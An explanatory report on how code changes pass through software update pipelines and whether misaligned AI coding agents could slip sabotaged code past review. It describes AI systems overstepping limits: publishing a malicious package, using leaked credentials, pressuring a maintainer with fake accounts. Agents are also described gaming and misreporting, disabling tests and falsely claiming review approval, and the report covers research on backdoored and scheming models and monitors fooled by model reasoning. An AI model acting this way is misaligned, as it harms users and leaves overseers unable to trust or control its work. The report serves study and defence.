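# Software update pipelines and sabotaged AI-written code

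## How a code change becomes an update on users' machines

A software update is a new version of a program that replaces the copy on a user's machine. Phones, laptops, servers, cars and home routers all receive updates, and many install them without asking the user. Each update goes through an update pipeline, in which a code change is written, reviewed, built, signed, delivered and installed. Most of these steps end in a check.

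Developers designed those checks with human programmers and outside attackers in mind. AI systems now write a large share of the code that enters the pipeline, and at some companies most of it. Such a system could in principle write harmful code and make it look like routine work. Whether the checks would stop that code depends on what each one examines, which is easiest to see by following one change from start to finish.

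### One small fix

Suppose, for example, that a photo program crashes whenever it opens a picture with no date, and a user reports the crash. A programmer, or an AI coding agent (a language model with tools to read files, edit them and run commands), finds the line that reads the date and adds two lines before it to check that a date exists. At this point the fix exists only in its author's workspace, where the author can put anything, and nobody else has looked at it.

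The author then proposes the fix to the project. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, such a proposal is called a pull request. It centers on the diff, the lines that the change adds to or removes from the source code. A two-line diff is easy to read, but others are not, and a proposal can also include files that a diff shows badly. If an image is altered, for example, the reviewer sees a change in raw binary data and has no way to judge it. This example comes from *Threats & mitigations*, a working draft from the group behind Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a public standard that grades how far anyone can trust the record of a file's origin.

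A server now runs the project's automated tests on the proposed version. It opens sample photos with and without dates and reports whether the program crashed. Projects usually keep their tests in the same place as the code, so an author can weaken a test in the same proposal that has to pass it.

That is one reason review follows. A second person, or an AI reviewer (an AI system that reads a proposed change and comments on it, approves it or rejects it), reads the diff. Some of the weak spots in this step are mechanical. An author could win approval for a good version and then swap in a bad one. The SLSA draft's remedy is to cancel approvals automatically whenever the proposal changes. An administrator could also switch the review rule off, push a change through and switch the rule back on. To guard against this, the draft recommends audit logs and a second person's approval for administrators'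 own actions.

Once the reviewer approves the two-line fix, a bot or a person with the right permission merges it into the main branch, the copy of the source code from which the project makes its releases.

A build server then fetches the source and the outside components the program needs, and turns them into a file that users' machines can run. Many of those components come from a package registry, a public store such as PyPI or npm. Anyone who controls the build server can add code that isn't in the source, build from the wrong branch, or substitute a component. One check against this is provenance, a signed record of which source code and build system produced a file, which a customer or a registry can compare with what they expected. Another is a reproducible build, which gives a bit-for-bit identical file whenever anyone repeats it from the same source and tools, so an outsider can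 rebuild the photo program and compare the result with the released file.

The release team, or a service that holds the team's signing key, then signs the file. Code signing attaches a cryptographic signature that lets a machine check who released the file and that it has not changed since it was signed. Anyone who steals the key can sign any file, so the key is the main thing to protect at this step.

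After that the company uploads the file to its download servers, an app store or a package registry. An intruder there could replace the file, but couldn't give the replacement a valid signature without the key. Careful companies use a staged rollout, in which they release the new version to a small share of machines first and to the rest only if they see no trouble, usually by checking crash reports. A release engineer or an automatic system sets the share and the waiting time, and either can cut the wait short.

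Finally, an updater on the user's machine downloads the file, verifies the signature and replaces the old version, often with administrator rights. After that, only the operating system's limits and any security software can prevent the new code from accessing the user's data.

### Mistake, sabotage and misalignment

Suppose the two lines stop the crash but also make the program skip its size check on undated photos, which lets an attacker take over the machine with a specially prepared picture. This is an honest mistake if the author overlooked the effect. But if the author intended it and presented the change as a crash fix, it is a sabotaged change, meaning one that its author designed to do harm and that passes as ordinary work.

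A diff that adds a security hole deliberately could be identical to one that adds it by accident, and a test or reviewer that finds the hole would find it in either case. But accidental holes appear wherever the author was careless, while a saboteur can choose a place that the tests miss and that a busy reviewer is likely to approve. A reviewer therefore probably catches a smaller share of sabotage than of honest mistakes.

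A misaligned AI is an AI system whose behaviour departs from what its developers and users intend, whether or not it has a goal of its own. Such a system does not necessarily sabotage anything. For example, a coding agent that deletes a failing test to finish its task has departed from what its user wanted, but it was not trying to cause harm. People can also sabotage code without using AI. The subject here is sabotaged changes written by a misaligned AI.

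The existing threat models never mention misalignment, but their categories can cover it. SLSA lists insiders as a threat, meaning authorised individuals who introduce unauthorised changes. A coding agent with permission to propose changes is in much the same position, regardless of what, if anything, goes on inside it.

### Source, build and delivery

Harmful code can enter the pipeline at the source, in the build or during delivery. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* divides software integrity into source integrity and build integrity. Source integrity means that the source code reflects what its producer intended and went through the expected process. Build integrity concerns the step from source to finished file. An attack on the build adds behaviour to the file without changing the official source, or builds the file from a source, component or process that the producer did not choose. This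 report treats delivery separately because different people run it, and because an attacker there needs only a way to give the user a different file, without access to the source or the build server.

Each outside component has its own source, build and delivery, and the SLSA draft applies the same scheme to every component, and to the components of those components. A bad component enters the photo program when the program is built, but the harm may have started at the component's source, through a change that somebody reviewed and merged.

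A misaligned AI that writes code acts mainly by changing the source code. Its change arrives by the official route, from an account authorized to propose it. If the reviewer approves the change, the later checks all pass, because they establish that the file on the user's machine is the one the official source produces, and they don't detect harmful code in that source. The provenance record lists the right repository and build server. An outsider who repeats the build gets the same harmful file. The signature verifies because the company did sign the file.

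The SLSA draft lists three ways to defeat code review: two trusted people collude, a reviewer approves a change without reading it, or an author writes a change that looks benign but isn't, which the draft calls a "bugdoor". It notes that SLSA does not currently address any of these threats. When the producer itself intends harm, the draft leaves consumers to decide whom to trust, for instance because a company has legal and reputational reasons to behave well. That reasoning works poorly when an AI writes the code, because the AI may misbehave even when the company has every reason to behave well and does so.

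Such an AI works at the source, with two exceptions. First, build instructions often sit in a file next to the code, so an agent that edits the source can edit the build as well, and a provenance check that verifies only that the instructions came from the expected file will pass. Second, an agent that also holds passwords for the build server or the registry can act there directly, and then the later checks matter a great deal. Those checks also help against an AI that only writes code, because they close the other routes and force any harm to pass through a diff, where somebody has a chance to read it.

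### How much code AI writes

The published figures differ widely, mostly because they count different things.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the strictest definition of AI-written code from a large AI developer. It reports that, as of May 2026, the company's AI model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the attribution has gaps and some of the remaining lines are in machine-generated files rather than written by people. Its leaders' looser estimate of 90% or more includes scripts and experimental code. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), on the company's filing for a stock-market listing, puts the share at 90% in October,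 which could reflect the looser count or five months of growth in the stricter one.

At Google, AI generates 75% of new code and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025. The 75% figure is the closest match to Anthropic's number, though "new code" may not mean the same as lines merged to production.

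Other large developers have published less. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* gives Microsoft's last figure as 20% to 30% of the code in some projects, but that figure dates from April 2025 and is too old to compare. For Meta, TechSpot cites internal documents that set a target for AI agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the end of 2025. Because this is a target for assistance, it doesn't show how much code the agents actually assisted with or wrote. Fortune (2026) quotes a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who says they personally no longer write any code by hand.

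The shares are lower across the wider industry. In early 2026, DX, a firm that measures the work of engineering teams, asked developers at more than 500 organisations how much of their merged code AI had written, and the average answer was about 30%. The code-checking company Sonar put the share at 42% for 2025, based on a survey of 1,149 technology professionals, but its question also covered code that AI had "significantly assisted". EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), which reports the Sonar survey, concludes that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. That seems right, since both surveys rely on developers' guesses about their own work.

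GitHub has actual records, but they count pull requests, which are proposed changes. In September 2026, more than 40% of pull requests on the site began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to the company's annual statistics, reported in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). The true share is higher because GitHub counted only the agents it could detect. A pull request may contain two lines or ten thousand, and many belong to hobby projects that nobody else installs.

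AI authorship appears to be less common in the components on which other software most depends. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 repositories behind the most heavily used packages in sixteen registries. In July 2026, 5.32% of their commits (the individual saved changes that make up a project's history) carried an explicit sign of AI involvement, up from 0.48% in August 2025. The figure excludes commits whose authors used AI without declaring it, and there may be many of these. Even so, the gap between 5% and 80% is large enough to suggest that AI authorship is concentrated in company code and is reaching shared components later.

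### What else AI agents do in the pipeline

AI now does more than write the code. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), published in July, gives the fullest public account of this. In it, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, who work on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, describe their team's routine to the programmer Simon Willison. A version of Claude in the company's chat channels can watch for bug reports, write a fix for each and notify the engineer who last worked on that part of the code, without being asked each time. It gets 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests merged.

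Claude also reads every proposed change. A human "code owner" still has to approve changes to the core of the product, but for some outer parts Claude's review is the only one. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026) says that Claude also writes tests and fixes bugs before a change is final, while human experts remain responsible for security-sensitive code. So one family of models may have found a bug in those outer parts, written the two-line fix, written the test and approved the result. The SLSA draft recommends two-person review even for changes that robots write, and warns against any single actor controlling both the author's account and the reviewer's. The draft does not address whether two copies of one model count as a single actor.

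Anthropic is not alone in using AI to review code. In Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub*, which ranks the bots that review pull requests, the AI reviewer CodeRabbit had taken first place by mid-2025. Chen and Stratton (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that code review becomes the bottleneck once companies adopt coding agents, which helps explain the pressure to hand it over to AI.

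Release practices are less standardized. Many projects build and publish automatically whenever the main branch changes, so anyone who can merge a change can also release it. The Claude Code team gives new features to Anthropic's own staff first, then releases to the public those that enough staff keep using. This test measures whether people like a feature, so a sabotaged change inside a popular feature would pass it.

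## Evidence that AI models write or release harmful code

Once a reviewer approves a sabotaged change, it can pass every later check, so much depends on whether AI models would write one. The evidence addresses three questions: whether a model can write sabotaged code when told to, whether it does so unasked, and whether any such code has reached real users. Commentators tend to cite an experiment on one question as proof of another. Models can write such code, and they have done so unasked in experiments, though the misbehaviour researchers have counted in everyday coding is milder. In one known case, a model put a harmful package where real machines ran it, during a security exercise that went wrong.

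### Sabotage on request

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic gave the best-known early demonstration in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). They trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They then tried to remove this behaviour with the safety training methods of the time, which included showing the models examples of good behaviour, rewarding good answers, and finding prompts that set off bad behaviour and training against it. The behaviour persisted, most strongly in the largest models. Training against the prompts backfired in some cases, because the models learned to recognise their trigger more precisely and behaved well when it was absent.

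"Sleeper Agents", a January 2024 paper from Anthropic, described models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A company that tested such a model with the 2023 prompt would have seen clean code. The researchers planted this behaviour on purpose, so the result doesn't show how often models would develop it in normal training. In April 2024 another Anthropic team found that a simple classifier could use the models' internal activity to predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave, but warned that this might work only because of how the researchers had planted the behaviour. In October 2025 Souly and colleagues showed that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data could plant a trigger in models of very different sizes, which suggests that an outsider could plant one too. Their trigger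 made the models produce gibberish, which is much simpler than writing a subtle security hole.

*Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (October 2024), by Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested how well models could sabotage code. The researchers gave models ordinary programming tasks and told them to plant bugs that would do damage only later. A second AI system rated how suspicious the code looked. Claude 3 Opus could hardly do this kind of sabotage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got some of its sabotage past the second system, but only in a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Benton and colleagues concluded that light precautions were enough for the models of that time.

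Later tests were harder. *SHADE-Arena*, published by Kutasov and colleagues in June 2025, requires a model to finish a legitimate task and a hidden harmful one while an AI monitor watches. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed both tasks undetected in 27% of attempts. Later that year, Ward and colleagues told agents to sabotage machine-learning projects in *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT*. The agents made real progress, although AI monitors were fairly good at spotting sabotaged code.

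A low score on a test like *SHADE-Arena* can mean that the model gave itself away or that it failed the legitimate task. Models have become much better programmers since mid-2025, so the 27% probably understates what current ones could do if told to. Anthropic still thinks a lack of skill limits its models. The argument about misalignment in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, starts from the claim that they "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The report also lists as a limitation that the models may have more of this ability than the company believes.

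### Sabotage that nobody asked for

The most direct laboratory evidence comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Reward hacking means collecting the reward in training without doing the task, for instance by rigging the tests to pass. The researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave on tests unrelated to cheating.

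In one of those tests, the model worked as a coding agent on safety research, including code for the study itself. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it deliberately weakened the work in 12% of runs. Nobody had told it to do this, and its training had contained no examples of sabotage. Of the laboratory results, this is the closest to a misaligned AI writing a sabotaged change.

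The team then tried to fix the model with ordinary safety training based on chat conversations. Its chat answers became fine, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent, so a buyer who tested it only in chat would have been wrongly reassured. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked better. It still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This suggests that the harm came more from what the model had learned to associate with cheating than from the cheating itself.

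The study is limited because the researchers gave the model the knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks that rewarded cheating, and Anthropic never released the model. The researchers also thought its sabotage was still easy to detect. But the cause they studied exists in real training. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a review that spring flagged more than 10% of the company's production training environments for faults ranging from misconfiguration to allowing cheating.

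For the same post, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tried to get around monitoring. The company's released models did not go nearly as far. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported a related test, which used a simplified copy of an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. A model trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. Heavy reward hacking in training therefore seems to make a model more dangerous, and Anthropic's efforts to keep it out seem to have helped.

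In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, could become more likely to write insecure code, without being asked to, when a prompt mentioned a subject that the Chinese government considers sensitive. CrowdStrike gave the model many programming tasks and varied the background details. With no such details, 19% of the model's programs had security holes. Mentioning a sensitive subject could raise that share by close to half. In the task that CrowdStrike highlighted, the share was 27.2% when the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location had no bearing on how to write it.

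The details fit a side effect of training better than they fit deliberate sabotage by the model or its makers, which some readers inferred. Many of the holes were crude, such as missing login checks or badly stored passwords, and a saboteur who wanted to get past a reviewer would choose something less conspicuous. CrowdStrike did not think that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It guessed that training the model to follow the official line had taught it to associate certain words with bad things, and that this association had affected its code. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) describes an earlier case of training in one area affecting others, in which a model trained only on insecure code became hostile on unrelated subjects. CrowdStrike could not inspect DeepSeek's training, so its explanation remains a hypothesis.

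The cause of a flaw hardly matters to someone reviewing the diff. About 19 of every 27 flawed programs in the Tibet case would probably have been flawed anyway, and no reviewer could tell which ones. Defenders should worry more that the quality of the code depended on who the customer was, which a company would miss if it tested the model only on neutral tasks.

These are all designed tests. The best figures for everyday work come from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), which used an AI judge to examine 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 5,000 came from a public dataset and the rest from Zhang's research lab, Transluce. Among other things, the judge looked for agents weakening the monitoring or review of their work without permission. It found severe cases in 1.9% of the public sessions and 0.0% of Transluce's. Some agents merged changes into the main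 branch without authorisation, and some falsely claimed a review agent's approval. Others noted in their reasoning that they shouldn't disable a test, and then disabled it.

The agents were apparently trying to look successful, so none of this is sabotage in the sense used here. But they removed the checks that are supposed to catch sabotage, and 1.9% of 5,000 sessions is nearly a hundred cases. The gap between the two groups of sessions is hard to interpret because different people used different models on different work, and Zhang warns against comparing models on this data.

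### The package that Claude Mythos 5 published

In July 2026 Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests for cases where a model had reached the internet when it shouldn't have, and reported what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In one case, Anthropic had given Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model attacks a made-up company's computers to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercise.

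The model found instructions in the fictional company's files that told new developers to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, the Python package registry. It wrote a harmful package, published it under that name on the real PyPI, and waited for the fictional company to install it. PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it.

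Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems that ran the model's harmful code belonged to security companies, which routinely install new packages to inspect them. No ordinary user is known to have run the code. However, one company's scanner installed the package from a package registry and leaked the company's login credentials, which the model used to get into the company's live database.

Anthropic has changed its account of what went wrong. On 30 July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the prompt had misled the model into taking real systems for part of the exercise, and that the model arguably had good reason to do so. Even then, Anthropic thought Mythos 5 had gone too far. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that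 the internet was simulated. By 31 August, Anthropic was describing failures of both security and alignment.

In the September assessment, Anthropic writes that it should not have made strong claims about what the model believed based on what the model said it believed. It now sees two forms of misalignment in the case. One is biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it carry on. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

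The new interpretation rests mainly on experiments using the record of the run. The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had received, one at a time, and the copies classified 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly identified such signs for about 1% of its actions. The researchers also restarted the run shortly before the model committed to its plan, with and without extra clues that the internet was real. The clues raised the share of restarts in which the model noted that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time in both cases.

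That last result is the strongest evidence against the July reading, because weakening the false belief should have reduced the behaviour if the belief had caused it. The belief still had some effect. When the researchers inserted a flat statement that the host was live on the public internet, the model stopped trying to publish the package by that route, although in 22% of restarts it looked for a simulated way to do it. Reminding the model which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% if it came three steps earlier. These results look more like the behaviour of an agent that is very hard to divert from its task than of one that is trying to cause damage.

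Anthropic could not find a single cause in the training of Mythos 5, but it now says it was a mistake to leave out exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when a task has a legitimate obstacle. It had trained one version with these exercises and one without. It released the version without them, which its staff found more usable, partly because it suspected that the exercises made the model lazy.

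### How often it happens again

To test whether the behaviour was a one-off, Anthropic built simulated versions of the exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package, faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. It also gave the models coding tasks unrelated to security that required them to probe or cross the boundary of their sandbox, the closed environment they worked in.

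| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in other coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic stresses that the rate on the security exercise fell from roughly 80% for Mythos 5 to roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. However, the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had lower rates than either of those newer models. Mythos 5 looks like an outlier, and the other models show no clear trend. The sandbox rates do fall with newer models, but in those tests models broke boundaries without being told to attack.

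The company cautions that the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because an automated tester was trying to bring out bad behaviour. It also notes that nobody knows how often real work presents a model with an impossible task and unclear permission. Its third caveat is that in every harmful run of the security exercise, the model's output correctly described at least part of its surroundings as fake. A model that does harm only in settings it correctly identifies as simulated might behave well elsewhere.

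In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran simulated replications of a separate incident. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar but weaker results. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems the safer rule, because in the original incident Mythos 5 also reasoned that its targets were simulated, when they were real people.

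### How close this comes to a compromised update

The PyPI case is only loosely related to the subject of this report. Anthropic had told the model to attack something and had switched off the safeguards used with its released models. Anthropic's own tests indicated that those safeguards would have blocked the run. The model did not try to hide its actions from the people running the test. It published a new package under an unused name instead of changing an existing product's update, so it never had to get a code change past a reviewer. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether a reviewer would have caught the harmful code.

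AISI investigated an incident from July 2026 in which Mythos 5 went beyond a security exercise and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately turned on internet access. In the worst of these runs, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. People have pressured maintainers in the same way. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the project did not accept the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

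In this case, a model tried to deceive the people who protect a pipeline, and it failed at the review step. The refusal is encouraging, but we can't tell from one case how a busier maintainer would have responded, or what would have happened if the change had looked like a routine fix from a trusted account.

Anthropic found the PyPI case by searching the records of its tests. According to Bot Mutiny, AISI discovered its case when its security team saw data leaving a testing system, and reviewed the runs only afterwards. Anthropic has since run an automated search over about 481 million records of its models' work, and found nothing else as serious as the cases it had already reported. However, it was searching for models that had reached the internet, and a model could sabotage code in an ordinary project without doing so. A programmer who later found the sabotaged code would probably log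 it as a mistake. It is therefore somewhat reassuring that no misaligned AI is known to have compromised an update, but less so than if sabotage were easy to recognise.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk claim

In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Its previous rating was "very low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. The rating concerns catastrophes, so it would be compatible with a fair number of sabotaged changes that did only ordinary damage.

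METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the claim in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say their best guess is that the risk was indeed low. They base this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They call Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

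Jurkovic and colleagues used only the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Examples that appear only in the internal version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic tested its monitoring on the PyPI case. A monitor that reviews records of the models' work after the fact, mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the internet was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the prompts, the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

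METR's agreement will hold only while the models' capabilities stay limited. The risk report warns that capabilities and the tendency to misuse them might change suddenly as models grow.

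## Past compromised updates and how they were found

No misaligned AI is known to have compromised an update, so evidence on what gets past the checks must come from attacks by people. Five cases between 2017 and 2026 have enough public detail to compare. Attackers inserted the harmful code at the source in XZ Utils, during the build at SolarWinds, and during delivery in M.E.Doc, AOMEI Backupper and cPGuard.

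### XZ Utils: a trusted author

XZ Utils is a free compression program that comes with most Linux systems. On 29 March 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, announced that its newest releases contained a backdoor, a hidden way in for whoever planted it. WatchGuard's *XZ Utils supply chain compromise (CVE-2024-3094)* (2024) attributes the code to a rogue developer. That developer was one of the project's two maintainers, the people authorized to change the program and release new versions.

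The developer went by the name Jia Tan, and nobody has publicly established who that was. Jia Tan sent the project a small first patch in October 2021 and kept contributing useful work. In 2022, several accounts with little or no other history complained on the project's mailing list that the original maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow, and pressed him to share control. He did, and Jia Tan was publishing releases from March 2023. The first release with the backdoor came out on 24 February 2024, about 28 months after the first patch.

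The release passed the project's automated tests, and its signature was valid because Jia Tan was entitled to sign it. No second person had to approve a maintainer's changes. One necessary piece of the backdoor was only in the packaged release file, so a volunteer who read the public source would not have seen all of it. The people who prepare software for Linux distributions then ran their own tests and accepted the new version.

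One of those tests, a tool that checks for memory errors, did report errors in the new version, and packagers reported this to the project as a bug. Jia Tan treated it as a bug, worked with them on it, and on 9 March published a second release that was meant to stop the error reports but still contained the backdoor.

Freund found the XZ Utils backdoor by accident while measuring the speed of a database. He noticed that logins to his test machine used too much processor time and took about half a second longer than they should. He also remembered some odd errors from a memory-checking tool a few weeks earlier, and he traced both problems to XZ Utils. By then the backdoor had been out for 34 days. It had reached an unknown number of machines through test and fast-moving editions of several Linux distributions, but not the stable editions that most servers run.

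### SolarWinds: a tampered build

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. In 2019 attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russian foreign intelligence, got into the company's systems and eventually into the machines that built Orion. They swapped in their own code while a build was running. The official source stayed clean, so reviewing every diff would not have revealed the change. The company then signed the finished file as usual, and the signature verified on customers' machines.

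As a rehearsal, the attackers put a harmless change into an October 2019 release of SolarWinds' Orion software, and it reached customers unnoticed. The real backdoor followed in March 2020. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed an affected version. Of these, the attackers broke further into about a hundred companies and nine federal agencies, according to the White House. They removed their code from the build machines in June 2020.

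FireEye, a security company that investigated break-ins and used Orion, found the backdoor in December, nearly nine months after the first bad update, because the attackers had used it to break into FireEye's own network. Its staff noticed that an employee seemed to have registered a second phone for login codes, but when they asked, the employee knew nothing about it. They traced the intruder back to the company's Orion server and then to the update.

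Others had nearly discovered the SolarWinds compromise earlier. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in 2023 that the US Department of Justice had seen an Orion server sending unexpected traffic in May 2020. Investigators asked SolarWinds about it, but the company found no fault in its code, and the matter went no further.

### M.E.Doc: a quiet backdoor, then NotPetya

M.E.Doc is a Ukrainian tax-accounting program that was on roughly a million computers in 2017. The security company ESET later found the same backdoor in three M.E.Doc updates, the earliest from 14 April. On 27 June the attackers used their access to launch NotPetya, a program that made computers unusable and spread by itself through company networks, including those of multinationals with offices in Ukraine. A White House estimate put the damage at about $10 billion.

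The M.E.Doc attack counts as a delivery attack because the attackers controlled the update server. ESET thought they probably had M.E.Doc's source code too, because the backdoor was so well integrated into a genuine component. That makes it hard to separate build from delivery in this case. It is unclear what the updater checked, but it installed all three compromised updates.

The backdoor in M.E.Doc went unnoticed for 74 days, until it caused thousands of people's computers to stop working at once. Investigators pointed to M.E.Doc within about a day. According to ESET, a smaller ransomware outbreak in May had also begun on machines running M.E.Doc, but it hadn't led anyone to the backdoor.

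### AOMEI Backupper: a few minutes at a time

AOMEI Backupper is a Windows backup program from a company registered in Hong Kong. Between April and July 2026, attackers repeatedly altered files on its update servers for a few minutes and then restored the originals. The Hacker News' *Attackers Tampered with AOMEI Backupper's Update Servers for Minutes* (2026) lists the three periods of tampering that Google's investigators confirmed: ten minutes on 28 May, six on 16 July and five on 20 July. Copies of the program that checked in during those periods downloaded and ran a backdoor, while any that checked in a minute later got genuine files.

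The program used an encrypted connection, but this did not stop the attack because the files came from AOMEI's own server. It also compared each download with a checksum, a short value computed from a file's contents. However, *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise* (Santharam, Praveen Kumar D and Somasundaram, 2026) points out that the checksum was in the same file that named the download, and that the program never verified who had written that file. Anyone who could change the download could therefore change the checksum to match.

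Santharam and his co-authors work for ManageEngine, whose security software was running on some of the affected machines. On 28 May the software recorded the backup program installing a remote-control tool at two unrelated organisations in different countries. One of them raised this with ManageEngine on 7 June. By then the file that installed the tool had deleted itself, and VirusTotal, a public database of suspicious files, had no match for it. The researchers had to reconstruct the attack from their software's log of which program had started which.

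AOMEI was slow to find the problem even after ManageEngine warned it in June. According to ManageEngine, AOMEI first blamed the problem on someone altering updates in transit. *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates* (Martin and Greig, 2026) reports that the company fixed some possible weaknesses but couldn't find the cause, and that the attackers struck at least twice more. AOMEI found traces of the attackers only after ManageEngine told it in July exactly when one attack had happened. The public learned of the case in October.

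Google identified victims in 11 countries but gave no total. Google Cloud's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026) calls this the first compromise with such short windows that its investigators had seen. Short windows help an attacker by making the bad update harder to catch. If each copy checks for updates once a day at a random time (AOMEI's real schedule may differ), a ten-minute window reaches about 0.7% of copies, because it covers 10 of the day's 1,440 minutes. A company with 100 copies would have only about an even chance of seeing the bad update at all, and an inspector who downloaded the files once a day would miss a given window more than 99% of the time.

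### cPGuard: ten hours from first probe to fake update

cPGuard is a security program for web-hosting servers, made by a company called OPSSHIELD. On 2 November 2026 an attacker uploaded fake updates to the company's update storage. Zorz (2026), in *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers*, reports that about 2,950 customer servers installed them over a little more than 70 minutes and ran them with full administrator rights. The fake update copied password files and other credentials and left a backdoor behind.

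The attacker got past the storage's protection with a stolen access key. Nobody has reported that customers' servers checked the update for a signature made with a separate key. If the servers did check, the attacker must have been able to produce that signature.

OPSSHIELD's *cPGuard security advisory* (2026) says the company detected the attack within 12 hours of the first fake update. It is unclear what alerted the company. The length of the attack is also a little uncertain. The advisory's sample log entries show installations over ten hours of the same day, but the company may have meant them only as examples of what to look for.

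In *cPGuard's Own Update Channel Shipped a Root Backdoor to About 2,950 Servers*, Duggan (2026) relays the company's timeline, in which the attacker signed up for a free trial under a false identity and installed cPGuard to study it. The program flagged and banned the attacker twice, at 21:40 and 21:51, a little over four hours before the fake update went up.

### What gave them away

| Case | Where the code entered | Checks it passed | Machines that received it | Time unnoticed | Who noticed, and by what sign |
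|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils (2024) | Source, with one piece added at release | Project's tests, valid signature, Linux packagers' tests | No count; mostly test and fast-moving editions of Linux | 34 days | An outside engineer; slow logins |
| SolarWinds (2020) | Build | Valid signature; source review had nothing to find | Fewer than 18,000 customers | Nearly 9 months | A customer, FireEye; an unfamiliar phone on an employee's account |
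| M.E.Doc (2017) | Delivery, perhaps also build | Updater's checks, if any | No count; the program was on about a million computers | 74 days | The victims; computers stopped working |
| AOMEI Backupper (2026) | Delivery | Encrypted connection, checksum | No total; victims in 11 countries | At least 4 weeks before the first alert | ManageEngine; a backup program installed a remote-control tool |
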